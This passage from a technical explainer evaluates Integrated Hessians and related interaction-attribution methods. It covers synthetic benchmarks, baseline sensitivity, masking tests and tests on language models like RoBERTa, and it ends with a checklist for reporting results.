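$$y = 10\max(x_1,x_2) - 9\min(x_1,x_3) + 8\min(x_1,x_4) - \dots + \max(x_4,x_5)$$

For each label, they trained a network with two hidden layers and tanh activations until it explained more than 99% of the variance. They then compared each method's scores with the true interactions, both on single inputs and globally, where they averaged the size of each pair's scores over all inputs. The table gives the rank correlations.

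| Method | Products, single inputs | Min/max, single inputs | Products, global | Min/max, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 0.991 | 0.313 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Shapley Interaction Index | 0.992 | 0.271 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Hessian at the input | 0.008 | −0.086 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Contextual Decomposition | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.794 | −0.285 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | – | – | 0.855 | 0.878 |

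The input Hessian's correlation of 0.008 makes integration look more valuable than it is here. For products, the Hessian entry for $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 10 at every input, while the true contribution is $10x_1x_2$. Multiplying the entry by both features' values would give the true contribution without any integration. The near-zero correlation suggests that the comparison left out at least one of those values.

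The low scores for minima and maxima are harder to interpret, and kinks in these functions are one possible cause. A network can match 99% of the variance and still smooth out the kinks, which changes the second derivatives. On the exact function, a straight path from an all-zero baseline never crosses the line $x_1=x_2$, where the maximum switches from one feature to the other. Integrated Hessians would therefore give every pair a score of zero, and any other result would come from the network's smoothing. Paths from baselines drawn from the data do cross the kinks.

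But the Shapley Interaction Index uses no derivatives, and it scored only 0.271. The definition of a true interaction is probably part of the problem. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, the whole term is 3, the four-point difference is 3 − 1 − 3 + 0 = −1, and Integrated Hessians gives 0. The preprint compares scores with each pair's "true interaction contribution" but doesn't define it for these functions. If that contribution is the whole term, a method that correctly removes main effects will score lower for doing so.

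These results show that Integrated Hessians can recover simple products almost perfectly. They give much less reason to trust its ranking on a single input when the function bends sharply. Its lead of 0.04 over the Shapley index is too small to treat as a real difference without a measure of spread.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) uses a design that would have made the result clearer. It runs each explanation method on the true function and then on models fitted to noisy samples from it. Errors on the true function come from the explanation method, while additional errors on a fitted model can come from the model, which may have learned interactions that are not in the data.

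Even on the true function, the score depends on how interaction is defined. That benchmark uses $c(x_i-\mu_i)(x_j-\mu_j)$ as the correct interaction in some of its tests, where $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the feature means. With feature values of 0.2 and 0.8 and means of 0.5, this equals $-0.09c$. The four-point difference of the same product from a zero baseline is $+0.16c$.

### Randomisation checks

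Janizek and colleagues also checked whether the scores depend on what a network has learned. They computed scores on the five-feature product data for a network trained on the correct labels, one trained on shuffled labels and one with random weights. The first network's scores had a rank correlation of 0 with those of each of the other two.

A method that mostly reflected the input or the architecture would have failed this check, so passing is necessary, but it is not enough to show that the scores are accurate or useful. Scores computed on the coarse grid that inflates the interaction score of a product by 20% or 30% would pass, as would a score that splits interactions and main effects in an unhelpful way. Repeating this random-weight check on a large model requires only a few inputs and the rows of a few tokens.

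### Why the results may not carry over to language models

All of these experiments used five or ten independent features, and their labels contained no interactions among three or more features. A prompt has hundreds of tokens that depend on one another and passes through dozens of attention layers, and choosing a baseline for it is difficult.

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, tested how well results transfer. They first trained small networks to recognise two artificial languages with perfect accuracy, so the grammar determines which symbols have to interact. One language requires the first two symbols to match, and the other requires two types of brackets to nest correctly. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, to judge whether English sentences are acceptable, and checked whether each word interacted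 most strongly with its parent in the sentence's grammatical tree.

Their measure is the average relative rank of the expected partner. It is 1 if that partner always comes first and about 0.5 for random scores.

| Task | Baseline | Integrated Hessians | Shapley Interaction Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching symbols | Zero | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Matching symbols | Valid strings | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Matching symbols | Invalid strings | 0.31 | 1.00 |
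| Brackets | Zero | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Brackets | Other bracket type | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Brackets | Valid strings | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| RoBERTa | Zero | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| RoBERTa | Padding token | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Integrated Hessians scored close to chance on RoBERTa. The grammatical tree is only a guess at what the model uses, so no method could be expected to score 1, but the Shapley index scored much higher on the same sentences. Integrated Hessians therefore missed most of a pattern that was present in them. The sentences had at most 14 tokens, so their length doesn't explain the low score.

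Integrated Hessians got a perfect score with one baseline, so the paper's conclusion that it consistently fails on the artificial languages is too strong. A better conclusion is that success on a small task, even with a well-chosen baseline, did not predict success on a real language model.

### Known interactions in larger models

More recent tests give full-sized models inputs for which the correct interactions are known in advance. Baniecki and colleagues combine four labelled photographs into a grid and give CLIP models the grid with a caption that names the objects. The word "koala" should interact with the image patches that show the koala. The score is the share of the total interaction that falls on correct pairs of words and patches, and random interaction values score 0.25.

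With all four objects in the caption, the integrated Jacobians of Moeller and colleagues scored 0.86 on both CLIP and the larger MetaCLIP-2. A masking method based on Banzhaf interactions scored 0.79 on CLIP and 0.75 on MetaCLIP-2. Baniecki and colleagues' own best method, which measures how masking words changes an attention-based attribution, scored 0.90 and 0.86. This is good evidence for using second derivatives in models with two separate encoders, but the comparison did not include Integrated Hessians.

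There is less evidence for language models. The same paper tests its method on Gemma 3 prompts that each contain two to four word pairs people had labelled as interacting, and measures how often the method finds those pairs. It calls this analysis a qualitative showcase. The labels also show which words should interact, but the model may rely on other words.

In *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), Chen, Plaat and van Stein found that interaction scores between a transformer's internal components predicted the effects of removing components in models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also found that a component can contribute to an output without mattering for the task. When they removed the task from the input, the contributions of components that mattered changed, while those of components that acted like a constant offset did not. An analyst could apply this control to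 tokens by replacing the question in a prompt and checking whether the scores of the supposedly important pairs fall.

Hand-built models are still useful for testing code. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark of small models with known behaviour, includes one in which a yes-or-no feature c changes the weight on a number x. If the weight rises from 1 to 4, the function is x + 3xc. At x = 2 and c = 1, the output is 8, 6 of which comes from the interaction. Integrated Hessians should return two pair entries of 1.5 each, and self terms of 3.5 for x and 1.5 for c. Other values point to a bug or an inaccurate integral.

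### Sensitivity to the baseline

Changing the baseline changes the quantity being computed, so good convergence does not show that the baseline was a sensible choice. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews earlier work on Integrated Gradients and concludes that different baselines can give qualitatively different explanations.

The choice of baseline can have a large effect on attributions for images. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs, using a measure of how well the attributions identify important pixels. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero image, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

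Results on text are less clear. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) compared four baselines on a RoBERTa model that measures how strongly a text expresses goal-directed action. When they removed the highest-scoring words, zero, padding and average embeddings performed about equally well. The mask embedding was slightly but consistently worse, even though RoBERTa learned to fill in masked words. It also had the smallest completeness gap, so choosing a baseline by its gap would have selected the worst of the four.

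They preferred the zero baseline partly because its output was close to zero, although completeness does not require that.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses the mask embedding in a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens, and describes every point on the path as a state from training. Strictly, training covers only the two ends, because the model is never trained on a blend of a mask and a word.

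Interactions can differ substantially even when single-feature scores differ little. In Jumelet and Zuidema's matching-symbols task, changing the baseline moved Integrated Hessians from a perfect score to below chance. It therefore makes sense to compute the strongest rows with two defensible baselines and report which pairs keep their sign and approximate rank.

### Masking the strongest pairs

The last check uses the original model, with its original activations, routing and precision. For each of the strongest pairs, the analyst computes the four-point difference twice, once with all other tokens real and once with all of them masked. The same calculation on randomly chosen pairs is needed to tell whether the strong ones stand out. Ten pairs of each kind take at most 160 runs, or about 20 seconds for a 1,000-token prompt at the speed given earlier for Llama-3.1-8B.

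The stand-in should match the baseline at first, so that both methods make the same comparison. Trying a second stand-in then shows whether the result depends on the choice of stand-in. The two methods give different values even for a simple product, so the comparison should use signs and ranks.

A score can be correct even when masking has only a small effect. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes self-repair, in which other parts of a language model compensate for a removed component and make it look unimportant. One cause is the softmax in attention, which redistributes a removed component's weight among the rest. Other tokens can likewise compensate for a masked one, as the repeated answer does in the section on masking.

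Masking is also a poor test of the integral's accuracy. In Aghababaei and colleagues' experiments, word-removal results hardly changed beyond 50 integration steps, although the completeness gap kept shrinking until about 300.

### A reporting checklist

The right-hand column describes the sentence "Not bad", using the small network from the start of this section.

| Item | What to report | Example |
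|---|---|---|
| Scalar output | The exact number explained, such as a logit or log-probability | The network's output f, before any conversion to a probability |
| Baseline | The exact vector, or the distribution and number of draws | (0, 0), a neutral stand-in for each word |
| Activation changes | Every replacement, the value of b and the largest output error along the path | ReLU replaced by SoftPlus, b = 100; largest error 0.035, or 3.5% of the output change |
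| Path points and rule | The number of distinct points, their spacing and the weights | 300 midpoints on one path, weights t(−ln t) and −ln t |
| Completeness gap | The gap relative to the output change of the smoothed network | 0.5%, from the self terms |
| Stability | The change in the strongest pairs after doubling the points, or tripling them with midpoints | Pair entry 0.864 with 100 points and 0.866 with 300 |
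| Masking test | Four-point differences for the top pairs on the original network | 1 − (−1) − (−3) + 0 = +5, the same sign as the pair entry |

The report should also state whether a pair score is one matrix entry or the sum of two. In the example, one entry is 0.866 and the sum is 1.73.

Several rows of this table would be empty for the published example "this movie was not bad". Janizek and colleagues report the number of samples and the activation function, but no completeness gap, stability test or masking test for the sentence. They call their baseline the "zero-embedding", although the padding token's embedding need not be a vector of zeros. The sentence's five words have only 32 masked versions, so anyone with the model could run the masking test in seconds.
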